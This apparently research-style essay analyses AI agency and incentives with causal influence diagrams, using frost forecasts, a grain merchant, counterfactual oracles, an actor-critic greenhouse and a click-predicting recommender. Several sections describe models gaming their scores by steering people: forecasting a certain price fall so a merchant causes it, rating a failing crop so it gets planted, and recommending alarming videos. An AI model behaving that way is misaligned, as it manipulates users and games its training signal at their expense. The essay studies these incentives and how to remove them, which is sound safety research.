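The table shows the verdicts for the model trained on losses, after the price rises from 1 to 9.

| How the change reaches the model | Chance of the answer "frost", given frost / no frost | Does M_A respond? | Label of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice and no retraining | 0.9 / 0.1 | No | Chance node |
| Notice in the prompt, which the model ignores | 0.9 / 0.1 | No | Chance node |
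| Notice in the prompt, which the model uses | 0 / 0 | Yes | Decision, if it also passes the cut |
| Retraining at the new price | 0 / 0 | Yes | Decision |

A judgment about whether a language model is an agent is therefore incomplete unless it includes how the model could have learned of the change. We can even infer different utilities from the prompt and the training. A model trained on ratings but told in the prompt to limit losses might adapt to prices from one notice to the next and to users' tastes when a new version is trained.

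### Accuracy, ratings and outcomes

Developers often train on something other than the outcome the user cares about. The score node R represents the quantity that training increases, and its mechanism M_R is the scoring rule. Kenton and colleagues don't compare training targets for an adviser, so the labels here come from applying their definitions to the frost example with training included.

If the developer trains for accuracy, R records whether the answer was right, so its causes are the frost and the answer. If the developer instead counted a missed frost thirty times as heavily as a false alarm, the model would score best by answering "frost" every night, so M_A responds to M_R. This arrow is terminal because R has no children and the response disappears if every answer receives the same score. M_A also responds to the frost rate because the weather data are imperfect. If frost came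 on fewer than one night in ten, answering "no frost" every night would be right more often than answers based on the data. This arrow isn't terminal, because M_A would stop responding to the frost rate if frost no longer affected the score.

The timing of ratings matters. If the user rates each answer right after reading it, the rating depends only on the answer, and the only arrow into M_A comes from the user's tastes. If the user waits until morning and rates the answer by the night's losses, the rating depends on the outcome. The model can then get better ratings by adapting to the price of covers, the frost rate and the user's rule for covering, although the rating is still its only utility.

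If the developer trains on the outcome itself, U is the score node.

| Training target | Causes of the score | Terminal edge into M_A from | Other arrows into M_A from | Label if the score node is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | S and A | M_R | M_S | Chance node |
| Rating given at once | A | M_R | None | Chance node |
| Rating based on losses | U | M_R | M_U, M_H and M_S | Decision, with U as its utility |
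| Outcome | H and S | M_U | M_H and M_S | Not applicable, because U is already in the diagram |

The model's answer counts as a decision in every row as long as the diagram includes the score node. We can infer little from this alone about whether the model is trying to influence the user. For example, a model trained to predict frost accurately adapts its answers to the scoring rule, but has no incentive to influence whether anyone covers a crop.

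The last column shows how easily the answer can stop counting as a decision. When the user rates each answer immediately and the modeller leaves the rating out, nothing in the diagram can make M_A respond. When the developer scores answers for accuracy, M_A still responds to the frost rate. But it does so even after the experimenter hides the answer from the user, because the developer still compares answers with the weather, and that comparison is outside the diagram. The response therefore fails the second check.

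When ratings are based on losses, the outcome replaces the rating as the utility, because the answer affects the rating only through the outcome. The thermometer became the utility in the same way when the modeller left out the correctness of its readings. When ratings are based on accuracy, no other variable replaces the rating, because the answer affects it directly.

The score node's mechanism may also adapt. Some developers train a second program to predict people's ratings and then train the model on the predictions. If people began to rate differently and the developer collected new data, the predictions would change, and so would the model's answers. The diagram then has a path from the mechanism of people's ratings, through M_R, to M_A.

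Kenton and colleagues' recommender system, which scores its suggestions by predicted clicks, has such a path. An earlier paper judged the system safe because predicting clicks from the user's original opinions was supposed to remove any reason to change those opinions. But if the predictions are based on past users' reactions, the system's choices adapt to how its suggestions influence people, and the ordinary diagram doesn't show this. Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysing incentives from such a diagram is reliable only when no arrows enter the mechanisms of non-decision nodes.

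### Answers that affect their own truth

The model's answer doesn't affect whether frost comes, but it can affect prices. Suppose a grain merchant who trades enough to move the local price asks the model each week whether the price will fall. The price falls with probability 0.4 if the merchant ignores the forecast, 0.8 if the merchant believes a forecast of "fall" and sells early, and 0.3 if the merchant believes a forecast of "rise" and holds on to the grain.

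| | Merchant acts on the forecast | Merchant ignores the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| "Fall" is right | 80% of the time | 40% of the time |
| "Rise" is right | 70% of the time | 60% of the time |

A model trained for accuracy does best to answer "fall" when the merchant acts on its forecasts and "rise" when the merchant doesn't. M_A therefore responds to M_H, the merchant's rule for trading. This arrow isn't terminal, because M_H matters only through its effect on the model's accuracy, and the arrow disappears once the merchant's trades no longer affect the price.

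Merging the forecast and the trade into one node hides this arrow, because M_A and M_H become parts of a single mechanism. The merged node would still count as a decision with accuracy as a utility. But the diagram wouldn't show that the model forecasts a fall because the merchant will help cause it.

Leaving out the score node again makes the answer a chance node. The answer affects the score directly as well as through the price, so the model still adapts its forecasts to the price if the merchant stops listening, and this response fails the second check. The result is more surprising here because the price lies between the answer and the score, and under Kenton and colleagues' weaker guarantee, such a node should be enough to identify a decision.

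In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) analyse a question-answering system with nodes for the query, the answer, the state of the world and the reward. They assume that the answer is a decision and ask what the system has an incentive to control. In their terms, an agent has an intervention incentive on a node if the ability to control that node would raise the agent's maximum expected utility. To check whether a diagram allows such an incentive, they remove the arrows into the decision from observations that can't improve it, then look for a directed path from the node to the utility.

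The reward depends on the state of the world, so the system has an incentive to control that state, and the arrow from the answer to the world gives it a way to do so. In one example, a respected system predicts a company's bankruptcy and thereby causes investors to lose confidence in the company. The frost forecaster has the same kind of incentive, since it would score better if it could control the weather, but it can't do so because no path leads from its answer to the frost.

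A model can also be able to influence the outcome without adapting its answers to that influence. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* points out that in ordinary supervised learning the correct answers are generated independently of the system's answers. After deployment, the system keeps answering as if it had no influence, whether or not it does. A model trained on prices from before the merchant had any forecasts would learn that the price falls 40% of the time, so it would answer "rise" however the merchant reacted.

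### Honest forecasts and high-scoring forecasts

Now suppose the model gives a probability p that the price will fall. A common penalty is the squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the price falls and p² if it doesn't. This is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its true belief. The guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to 1956 and says that most work on scoring rules still makes it.

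Suppose the merchant sells more the higher the forecast is, so that the chance of a fall is 0.3 + 0.5p. This gives 0.3 when p is 0 and 0.8 when p is 1, as before. The expected penalty is

(0.3 + 0.5p)(1 − p)² + (0.7 − 0.5p)p² = 0.3 − 0.1p.

The penalty is lowest at p = 1, so the model scores best by forecasting a fall with 100% probability, even though the fall then happens only 80% of the time. The honest forecast is 60%, the only one that matches the probability that results from it (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6). Its penalty is 0.24, compared with 0.20 for the 100% forecast.

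Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call such a self-consistent forecast a fixed point in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where the only fixed point isn't the best-scoring forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it is extreme, like the forecast of a certain fall. Errors of more than 5–10% were common in their simulations.

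An honest forecast can still lead to a bad outcome. In their bank-run example, readers see the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money, and there are fixed points at a 10%, a 60% and a 90% chance of a run. Under the squared penalty, the 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected penalty of 0.09, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer the one that makes a run less likely. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* makes the broader point that rewarding accuracy gives a system a reason to make the world more predictable, even if its forecasts don't end up at a fixed point.

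A different scoring rule can help. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the usual model of forecasting and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a fixed point when there are two outcomes and influence is limited. This is impossible with more than two outcomes.

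Whether a model would learn to announce the certain fall depends on how the developer trains it. One method repeatedly refits the model to what happened after its last forecasts. If the first forecast is 40%, the merchant's reactions make the price fall 50% of the time, so the next forecast is 50%. The forecasts then rise to 55%, 57.5% and so on towards the honest 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such methods end at or near fixed points like this one. Training by trial and error, which tries different forecasts and keeps those that score best, would teach the model to announce the certain fall.

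With one-word answers, refitting can get stuck on either "fall" or "rise", since each is right more often than not once the merchant believes it. Suppose the model has settled on "fall", and the merchant's habits then change so that "rise" would be right 90% of the time. Trial-and-error training would switch to "rise", but refitting wouldn't, because nobody has seen what happens after that answer. Both models' answers are decisions that adapt to the scoring rule, but only trial and error compares the effects of different answers. An arrow from M_H to M_A therefore doesn't prove steering by itself. Any good price forecaster adapts when a large merchant starts to sell more.

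### The counterfactual oracle

AI safety researchers call a system that only answers questions an oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to remove an oracle's reason to influence people through its answers. On a small, random share of occasions, which they call erasures, nobody sees the answer. An automatic system records it, waits for the result and scores the oracle. Otherwise, people read the answer, but the oracle's reward is zero. The oracle therefore does best to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer.

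Everitt and colleagues draw this as two diagrams. In the first, people read the answer and no arrows lead into the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world. In the second, the oracle can earn a reward but no arrow leads from the answer to the world, so the oracle can't influence it. In the grain example, scored occasions have no arrow from the forecast to the merchant's trade. How the merchant reacts to forecasts therefore can't affect M_A, but how the merchant trades without a forecast still can, because that helps determine the price. The answer remains a decision, with the score as its utility, because a different scoring rule would produce different answers.

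The counterfactual oracle would answer "rise", which is right 60% of the time when nobody reads it and 70% of the time when the merchant reads and believes it. "Fall" would be right 80% of the time if the merchant read and believed it, but it would also double the chance of a fall.

The loss of accuracy can be larger. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw the prediction, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the published prediction was 6. Only a published prediction of 10.5 would have been correct. The network's error fell to zero for predictions that nobody saw, but not for published ones.

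Sometimes a user wants a forecast to turn out wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking an oracle about future risks so that people can act on the answer and prevent the harm. In its version of the design, the erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning, so nobody has to discard real answers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* draws the general idea as a single diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in only one copy, and the reward depends only on the other.

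Armstrong and O'Rourke's training method has practical limits. Somebody must be able to grade the unread answers, so asking whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. Asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure also defeats the purpose, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

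They also propose restricting the oracle to a short list of safe answers. This doesn't help the merchant, whose model has only two possible answers, one of which can still move the price. They recommend using such an oracle for questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle replies. The merchant's question fails that condition, because the best answer is "rise" if the model doesn't reply and "fall" if it does.

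Hiding answers during training also doesn't control what a language model does with its prompt. Suppose the developer trained the model only on unread forecasts and then froze it. A notice in the prompt says the merchant will trade on the answer and that the model should be right as often as possible. If the model can work out the consequences, it will answer "fall", and M_A will again respond to how the merchant reacts to forecasts.

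## Can the user and the model together pursue an outcome that neither pursues alone?

Neither a model trained for accuracy nor a user paid only to follow its advice is rewarded for how well a crop does, but together they may still choose whichever crop does best. The closest published case is a learning program with two parts, which Kenton and colleagues analyse in *Discovering Agents*. They draw one diagram of it with two agents and a coarser one with a single agent, and accept both as accurate.

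### The actor and the critic

Many programs that learn by trial and error consist of an actor, which chooses what to do, and a critic, which predicts how well each choice will turn out. Kenton and colleagues draw one round of such a program with six nodes. The letters below are theirs, so A now stands for the actor's choice, and S and R also change meaning.

- Q is the critic's list of ratings, one for each option.
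- A is the option that the actor chooses.
- S is the state of the world that results.
- R is the reward, which depends on the state.
- Y is the rating that the critic gave to the chosen option.
- W is the critic's score, −(R − Y)².

The choice affects the state, which affects the reward (A → S → R). The actor's utility, Y, is a function of the ratings and the choice, so the actor picks the option with the highest rating. The critic's utility, W, is a function of Y and the reward, so the critic does best to predict the reward accurately, whether the reward is high or low.

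Suppose the program runs a greenhouse and plants one of two crops each season. Barley thrives with probability 0.3 and oats with probability 0.7. The reward is 1 if the crop thrives and 0 if it fails, so these are also the expected rewards. If a crop thrives with probability p and the critic rates it y, the critic's expected score is

−[p(1 − p) + (p − y)²].

The best rating is y = p. With accurate ratings, the expected score is −0.21 for either crop, because 0.3 × 0.7 equals 0.7 × 0.3. The critic therefore doesn't score any better if the actor plants oats. The actor plants oats because their rating, 0.7, is higher.

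W depends only on the rating of the crop that the actor plants. If the actor never planted barley, the critic could rate it at anything below 0.7 without losing score. To avoid this, assume that the actor tries each crop now and then, often enough for the critic to rate both accurately but too rarely to affect the averages.

### Swapping the two crops

Now suppose new soil swaps the two probabilities, so that barley thrives 70% of the time and oats 30%.

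| | Old soil | New soil, critic's rule held fixed | New soil, both parts adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of barley / oats | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.7 / 0.3 |
| Crop planted | Oats | Oats | Barley |
| Rating of the planted crop (actor's utility) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Critic's expected score | −0.21 | −0.37 | −0.21 |
| Expected reward | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In the middle column, the experimenter changes the soil but prevents the critic from revising its ratings. The actor keeps planting oats, and its utility stays at 0.7 even though the crop now fails most of the time. The actor's rule, M_A, doesn't respond to M_S, the mechanism that sets each crop's chance of thriving, so Algorithm 1 draws no arrow between them. The critic's score falls, however, and once the experimenter lets it adapt, it swaps the ratings and the actor switches to barley.

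A modeller who leaves out the critic and its score keeps only A → S → R, and sees only the change from the left column to the right. In this model, the planting rule flips from oats to barley when the soil changes, and would also flip if the developer began to reward failed crops. The response to the reward rule passes both checks for a terminal edge. The reward has no children, and if planting had no effect on the crop, changing the reward rule would not make the program switch. Algorithm 2 therefore labels the planting choice as a decision and the reward as its utility.

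The more detailed diagram is consistent with this. Its mechanised causal graph has arrows from M_S, the state's mechanism, to M_Q, the critic's rule for rating, and from M_Q to M_A, the actor's rule. Kenton and colleagues describe this as an indirect effect of M_S on M_A. An analyst can follow this path and see that the program as a whole adapts to the soil. But Algorithm 2 removes the mechanisms from its final diagram and keeps only the ordinary nodes with their labels and colours, so someone given only that diagram can't trace the path.

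### Instrumental control incentives

Safety researchers use these diagrams to identify which parts of the world a system has a reason to influence. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) object that the earlier concept of an intervention incentive includes things that an agent would benefit from controlling but can't affect. Under that concept, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

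Their replacement counts only variables that the agent can influence with its decision. In their main example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. The decision affects attendance, which affects the test results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer can't control illness by putting the lecture online.

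Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call this an instrumental control incentive. Suppose an agent makes a decision D, and X is some other variable. Imagine that X took the value it would have had under a different decision, d, while the agent's actual decision still determined everything else. If this would change the agent's expected utility under every optimal policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols, the condition is

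E[U_{X_d} | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes],

where U is the agent's total utility and X_d is the value X would have had under d.

They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path leads from D through X to a utility. Even with such a path, whether the incentive exists depends on the numbers. The proof covers only diagrams with a single decision.

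### Three diagrams of one program

| Diagram | Decisions and their utilities | Paths from a decision to its own utility | Incentive to influence S or R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and critic both drawn as agents | Q has utility W, and A has utility Y | Q → Y → W and A → Y | The path test doesn't apply, because there are two decisions |
| Actor drawn as a chance node | Q has utility W | Q → Y → W | None |
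| Critic and its score left out | A has utility R | A → S → R | On both |

The greenhouse numbers match the bottom row. On the old soil, the program plants oats, and its expected reward is 0.7. If the crop's state were what it would have been with barley, the expected reward would be 0.3. The program therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the state.

In the middle row, the critic makes the only decision. Its ratings can't affect its expected score of −0.21 by changing the state, because no arrow leads from Q to A in this diagram. But if it rated oats, the planted crop, 0.5 instead of 0.7, its expected score would fall to −0.25. So the critic has an incentive to influence Y but none to influence the state or the reward.

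Kenton and colleagues report that in a private communication in 2019, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used the diagram in the middle row to question incentive analysis. Drawing the actor as a chance node seems reasonable, since the actor just follows the critic's ratings. But the path test then implies that the program isn't trying to influence the state or the reward, when in any practical sense it is. A method that gives the wrong answer for such a simple program might also wrongly classify a dangerous one as safe.

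Kenton and colleagues reply that the diagram is wrong and that their algorithms would have shown this. If the developer changed Y so that the actor gained from choosing the lowest-rated crop, the actor would plant barley on the old soil. If its choice no longer affected Y, it would stop adapting. The choice is therefore a decision, with Y as its utility. The correct diagram has two agents, so the single-decision test doesn't apply to it. Kenton and colleagues call for a new incentive concept for several agents, one that captures how the actor and the critic jointly influence the state and the reward.

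Following their warning about arrows into the mechanisms of non-decision nodes would also have revealed the mistake. In the middle row, the actor's choice is supposed to be a chance node, but its mechanism responds to the critic's.

The reply explains why Christiano's diagram misleads, but it doesn't show how to find the right incentives in the two-agent diagram. The path test covers only one decision. If an analyst applies it to each part separately anyway, the result is that neither has an incentive to influence the state, as Jørgensen and colleagues point out. For the actor, the state of the crop is a side effect of getting a high rating, and the definition of instrumental control incentives deliberately excludes side effects. An analyst who forgot the test's limit would therefore get the same false reassurance from the correct diagram.

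The coarse diagram in the bottom row gives the expected answer. Kenton and colleagues call it an accurate, less detailed description of the program but don't argue for this. Jørgensen and colleagues later proved it.

A path through the mechanisms, from the reward's to the critic's to the actor's, is not enough to fill the gap, because it would also exist if the actor always chose the lowest-rated crop. The program's choice would still depend on the soil, but the program would plant the worse crop every season. A concept of joint influence would have to capture the direction in which the parts push the outcome, as well as whether they respond to it.

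### The critic as part of the actor's rule

In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' forum post, Roman Leventov proposes another single-agent reading, starting from a version of the actor-critic algorithm in Sutton and Barto's textbook. He still treats the choice as a decision, but he doesn't consider the critic an agent with its own decision. He treats the critic's estimates as part of the actor's mechanism, along with the rule for choosing.

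Leventov offers this as his impression and doesn't derive it from a test, but it has some merit. The developer includes a critic only to improve the actor's choices. A person deciding between two crops also predicts how each would do, and nobody counts those predictions as a second agent's decisions. If the critic's ratings belong to M_A, then M_A responds directly to the soil, and the lack of an arrow from M_S to M_A no longer needs explaining.

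The drawback is that the experimenter can no longer hold the ratings fixed while testing the actor, so the greenhouse table loses its middle column. This matters little if one developer trains both parts together and only uses them together. It matters more for a model and its user, because the developer can replace the model without changing the user, and other users can consult the same model.

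### An employee who is paid to follow advice

A human user can have the same goals as the actor. Suppose a farm employee earns a bonus for planting whichever crop a model rates highest, and nothing for the harvest. The model's training rewards only how accurately it rated the crop that the employee planted. After the soil changes, the employee loses nothing by continuing to plant oats as long as the model still rates them highest. But once the developer retrains the model on the new results, the farm may switch to barley, just as it might if someone there were trying to improve the harvest.

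Whether the user and the model jointly pursue an outcome depends on the retraining. If the developer freezes the model, its ratings stay at 0.3 for barley and 0.7 for oats, and the employee keeps planting oats. The farm stays in the middle column of the table, with an expected harvest of 0.3. Neither the employee nor the pair responds to the soil, so a frozen model and an obedient user don't jointly pursue the harvest.

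Retraining also helps only if somebody plants the lower-rated crop. Suppose the model had underestimated barley and rated it 0.2. When the soil changes, the developer's new data cover only oats, so the model lowers its rating of oats to 0.3 and leaves barley at 0.2. The employee keeps planting oats and collecting the bonus, and the model's rating of oats is accurate, but the farm loses an expected 0.4 a season compared with planting barley. A programmer can make an actor experiment, but the employee has a reason not to, because planting barley would mean losing the bonus.

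### A user who reads the ratings

The published diagram has no arrow from the ratings (Q) to the actor's choice (A). Kenton and colleagues say that the state and the reward don't lie on a directed path from Q to W, and such an arrow would put them on one. In their diagram, the actor's rule changes when the critic's rule does. The employee reads the ratings before planting, so the farm diagram needs that arrow.

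The employee's rule, "plant the crop with the highest rating", then stays the same when the model's ratings change, so there is no longer an arrow from M_Q to M_A. The soil still affects what the employee plants, but the effect runs from M_S to M_Q, then to the ratings, and then to the choice. An experimenter who looked only at arrows between mechanisms would miss the steps after M_Q.

The new arrow also changes the incentive analysis. If the employee would follow the protocol even without the bonus, it is correct to draw the choice as a chance node. The path test now finds Q → A → S → R → W, so the diagram allows for the model having an incentive to influence both the state and the reward. The arrangement that misled Christiano's hypothetical analyst therefore produces a warning when the user reads the ratings.

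But the incentive may not favour a good harvest. Suppose oats thrive 70% of the time and barley 5%. If the model rates both accurately, the employee plants oats and the model's expected score is −0.21. If the model instead rates barley 0.05 and oats 0, the employee plants barley. The barley rating is accurate, and the expected score improves to −(0.05 × 0.95) = −0.0475. The model scores better because barley will almost certainly fail, which makes the outcome easy to predict.

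As with the grain merchant's forecasts, trial-and-error training could teach a model to do this, but refitting the ratings to past results would not, as long as the records cover both crops. The developer could also remove the incentive by scoring the ratings on separate trial plots, where the employee's choice would not affect the score. In either case, the model's ability to influence the harvest doesn't show that the model and the employee together pursue a good harvest.

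### Users who care about the outcome

Most people who ask for advice differ from the actor in a more basic way, because they care about the outcome as well as the advice. A grower who learns that the soil has changed, and that the model's ratings are out of date, will plant barley despite its low rating. Unlike the actor's rule, the grower's rule responds to the soil while the model's rule stays fixed, so the test identifies the harvest as the grower's own utility. The diagram shows the path from the grower's choice through the crop's state to the harvest without merging the grower and the model. The two may still achieve more together than the grower could alone, but no goal belongs only to the pair.

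Some users care about both following the model's ratings and getting a good outcome. Suppose the employee receives the bonus for following the ratings, plus a payment of 1 if the crop thrives. After the soil changes, a frozen model still rates oats higher. Planting oats is worth the bonus plus 0.3, and planting barley is worth 0.7, so an employee who knows about the soil follows the outdated advice only if the bonus is above 0.4.

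The label, however, changes at a bonus of 1, because the experimenter can set the chance of thriving to 1 for barley and 0 for oats, and an employee with a smaller bonus will then abandon the advice. For any bonus between 0.4 and 1, Algorithm 2 therefore labels the harvest as one of the employee's utilities, even though the employee behaves just like the actor after the actual change in the soil. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit of their method, since the paths in a diagram don't show the relative strength of incentives.

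A user who cares only about the outcome can also behave like the actor if nobody mentions a change. Kenton and colleagues note that people can be almost perfectly agentic in some settings and open to manipulation, like tools, in others. A grower who wants a good harvest but never hears about the soil, and trusts the model completely, also plants oats. The harvest is still the grower's utility, because they would adapt if told. Until someone tells them, their planting depends on the model's ratings, and they switch to barley only when the developer updates those ratings.

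## What does a separate node for the user's belief change?

If a grower plants the wrong crop because they haven't heard that the soil has changed, the mistake comes from a false belief. A diagram with an arrow directly from the AI's answer to the grower's action has no node for that belief, so it can't separate what the grower believes from what they want.

In the frost example, a belief node B can represent the probability the user assigns to frost after reading the answer. The diagram becomes S → A → B → H → U, with S → U as before. The user's old rule for getting from an answer to an action splits into M_B, which maps the answer to a belief, and M_H, which maps the belief to an action.

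Frost on an uncovered crop costs 10, so covering is worthwhile whenever the user's probability of frost is above one tenth of the price of covering. The table shows what a user who reasons correctly does after each of three changes.

| Change | Belief in frost after "frost" / "no frost" | Belief above which covering pays | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 / 0.05 | 0.1 | Covers after "frost" |
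| Model's accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.6 | 0.39 / 0.22 | 0.1 | Always covers |
| Chance of frost falls from 0.3 to 0.01 | 0.08 / 0.001 | 0.1 | Never covers |
| Price of covering rises from 1 to 8 | 0.79 / 0.05 | 0.8 | Never covers |

Without B, a change in the model's accuracy, the frost rate or the price alters M_H. With B, the first two alter only M_B, and a change in price alters only M_H. The belief node now represents how the user responds to the reliability of the answers, while the action node still represents how the user responds to consequences.

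This division holds only if the user acts on the belief as it stands. The causal test holds every other mechanism fixed, so one of its experiments lowers the model's accuracy to 0.6 while keeping the user's beliefs at 0.79 and 0.05. A user who acts on those beliefs still covers only after "frost", at an average cost of 1.66 a night. The best response is to cover every night at a cost of 1, and Kenton and colleagues' correctness theorem assumes that agents always find the best response. But a user who covered after "no frost" because the true chance of frost was 0.22 would not really believe 0.05. If B is to mean what the user believes, the user has to violate the theorem's assumption in this experiment, so only the two checks support the labels.

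### Four users and their verdicts

Kenton and colleagues don't draw a belief node for a person who takes advice, so the verdicts here come from applying their two checks. The model is frozen throughout, so its answer is a chance node.

Most people can't choose what to believe about tonight's weather, so suppose the grower's belief simply follows from the answer, the model's record and the frost rate. M_B then responds to M_S, but the response fails the second check because it would continue even if the belief had no effect on anything. A grower who had sold the crop would still think frost unlikely in a place where it had become rare. The arrow from M_A isn't terminal either, because hiding the answer leaves the belief at the frost rate however accurate the model is. B is a chance node, and the action is a decision with the outcome as its utility.

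Other people believe what is convenient. If the price of covering rises to 9 while the experimenter holds M_H at "cover if the belief is above 0.1", never covering costs less than covering after every warning. A grower whose beliefs respond to the price begins to doubt the warnings, until the belief after "frost" falls below 0.1 and the grower stops covering. If beliefs no longer affected covering, doubt would save nothing and M_B would stop responding to the price. The arrow from M_U to M_B passes both checks, so B is a decision. B and the action have the same utility, the outcome, so Algorithm 2 assigns both decisions to one agent.

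Some growers might be wishful thinkers who find frost harder to believe in the more they would lose from it, whether or not they could do anything about it. Their M_B also responds to M_U, but it still does so after the cut, so B is a chance node again. If the grower believes whatever brings peace of mind, the diagram needs a node for peace of mind as an effect of B. Algorithm 2 then finds two separate groups of terminal edges and counts one grower as two agents, unless the losses also shape the belief.

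Suppose a farm worker has instructions to cover the crop whenever frost seems more than 10% likely. The worker forms beliefs automatically and follows the instructions regardless of what covering costs. Neither M_B nor M_H has an incoming terminal edge, so there are no decisions and no agents. The worker can still look adaptive from outside. When the model's accuracy falls to 0.6, the worker covers the crop every night, and when frost becomes rare, the worker stops covering it. In a diagram without B, these are responses of M_H, and the rough rule that any node with an arrow into its mechanism is a decision would count the action as a decision. The full test doesn't, because the worker would respond in the same way even if an insurer had made the outcome independent of the covers.

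A worker who dislikes the cost of covering could also obey the instructions to the letter and bend the belief instead.

| User | Verdict with B | Verdict without B |
|---|---|---|
| Forms beliefs automatically, wants low losses | Action is a decision, belief is a chance node; one agent | Action is a decision; one agent |
| Believes what keeps losses low, wants low losses | Belief and action are both decisions; one agent | Action is a decision; one agent |
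| Forms beliefs automatically, follows a fixed protocol | No decisions; no agents | No decisions; no agents |
| Believes what keeps losses low, follows a fixed protocol | Belief is a decision, action is a chance node; one agent | Action is a decision; one agent |

Adding B changes where the adaptation appears, but not the number of agents in any of these rows. Correcting the worker in the last row requires changing the worker's beliefs, since the worker is already following the protocol.

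### How an automatic belief gets its rule

Milch and Koller (2013), in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*, give a procedure for adding belief nodes to a probabilistic network. In their example, an analyst wants to know whether Iraq is at least 80% sure that a missile attack would cause high or medium casualties at a US air base. The procedure finds that only two of the five variables Iraq has observed by that stage are relevant: whether an anthrax vaccine works and whether Iraq has developed the missile. It makes those two the causes of the belief node and uses the rest of the network to compute how they determine the node's value. With their numbers, Iraq is at least 80% sure only when the vaccine doesn't work and the missile exists.

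In the frost example, the same procedure would create a node for "the user thinks frost is at least 10% likely", with the answer as its only cause. At an accuracy of 0.9, the node is true after "frost" and false after "no frost". At 0.6, it is true after both. The belief node's rule therefore has to be recomputed whenever the model's mechanism changes. In Kenton and colleagues' terms, this dependence is an arrow from M_A to M_B.

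The nodes that Milch and Koller add only record beliefs, and the network describes the same events with or without them. B, by contrast, lies on the path to the action. Milch and Koller also assume that everyone starts from the same probabilities, so beliefs differ only because people have observed different things. This assumption rules out a grower who wrongly thinks the model is right 99% of the time. But their method can represent a grower who may not have read the answer, because it has one node for whether the agent observed something and another for the observed value, which can be "unknown".

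### Labels that lose the arrows

Modelling the user's belief as automatic has a formal drawback. Kenton and colleagues' third algorithm runs in the opposite direction to Algorithm 2, starting from a diagram with decisions and utilities already labelled (a game graph) and reconstructing the arrows between mechanisms. If both directions work, an analyst can keep the small labelled diagram and recover the large one when needed.

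Algorithm 3 finds the arrows into the mechanism of a decision D by checking every other node V in turn. It adds a hypothetical, unknown cause to V and tests whether that cause would carry any information about the agent's utilities downstream of D for somebody who already knows D and everything the decision-maker saw. If so, the rule for V matters to the decision, and the algorithm draws an arrow from the mechanism of V to the mechanism of D. Game theorists call such a node s-reachable. The algorithm never draws an arrow into the mechanism of a chance node or a utility.

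Their Theorem 3 gives two conditions under which labelling a mechanised graph and then reconstructing it returns the original. The graph must come from a game that satisfies the five assumptions behind the correctness theorem, and every mechanism with an incoming edge must have at least one incoming terminal edge. An automatic belief violates the second condition, because M_B has incoming edges from M_S and M_A and neither is terminal.

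For the grower with automatic beliefs, the original graph has three arrows between mechanisms: M_S → M_B, M_A → M_B and M_U → M_H. The reconstruction has four, all into M_H, from M_S, M_A, M_B and M_U. The arrow from M_A appears because, even if the grower's belief is known to be 0.79, news that the model's sensor had failed would change the chance of frost and so the expected loss. That is correct for a grower who second-guesses the belief, but for one who takes it at face value, the reconstruction puts the response to reliability in the wrong mechanism. In both cases the reconstruction loses the arrows into M_B, so the labelled diagram doesn't show that the user's trust depends on the model's record.

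The modeller can partly fix this by giving the model's accuracy its own ordinary node, with one arrow to the answer and another to the belief, and doing the same for the frost rate. The user's way of combining an answer, an accuracy and a frost rate then stays the same when the accuracy or the frost rate changes, so M_B no longer has to change. But this covers only the changes the modeller has thought of. If the developer starts training the model for something other than accuracy, and the user finds out, the change affects M_B through a route that has no node in the diagram.

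### The recommender

The missing arrows can lead to a wrong conclusion about incentives. Kenton and colleagues give the example of the recommender that scores its suggestions by predicted clicks. Its diagram has five ordinary nodes: a person's original opinion, the system's model of that opinion, the recommendation, the person's opinion after seeing it, and the predicted number of clicks. The prediction depends on the recommendation and the model of the original opinion, but not on the later opinion.

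Everitt, Carey and colleagues proposed this design to stop recommenders from pushing people towards extreme views, which may make their clicks easier to predict. No directed path leads from the recommendation through the later opinion to the predicted clicks, so by their path test the recommender has no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

That conclusion fails if a company fitted the prediction rule to past users' records, as companies commonly do. Suppose that alarming videos draw people in, so that they click more afterwards. The records include those extra clicks, so the fitted rule predicts many clicks for alarming videos, and the system recommends them. If people stopped being drawn in, a rule fitted to new records would predict fewer clicks, and the system would recommend something else. Kenton and colleagues say this can be interpreted as goal-directed influence on people, because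 the system adapts to how its recommendations change them.

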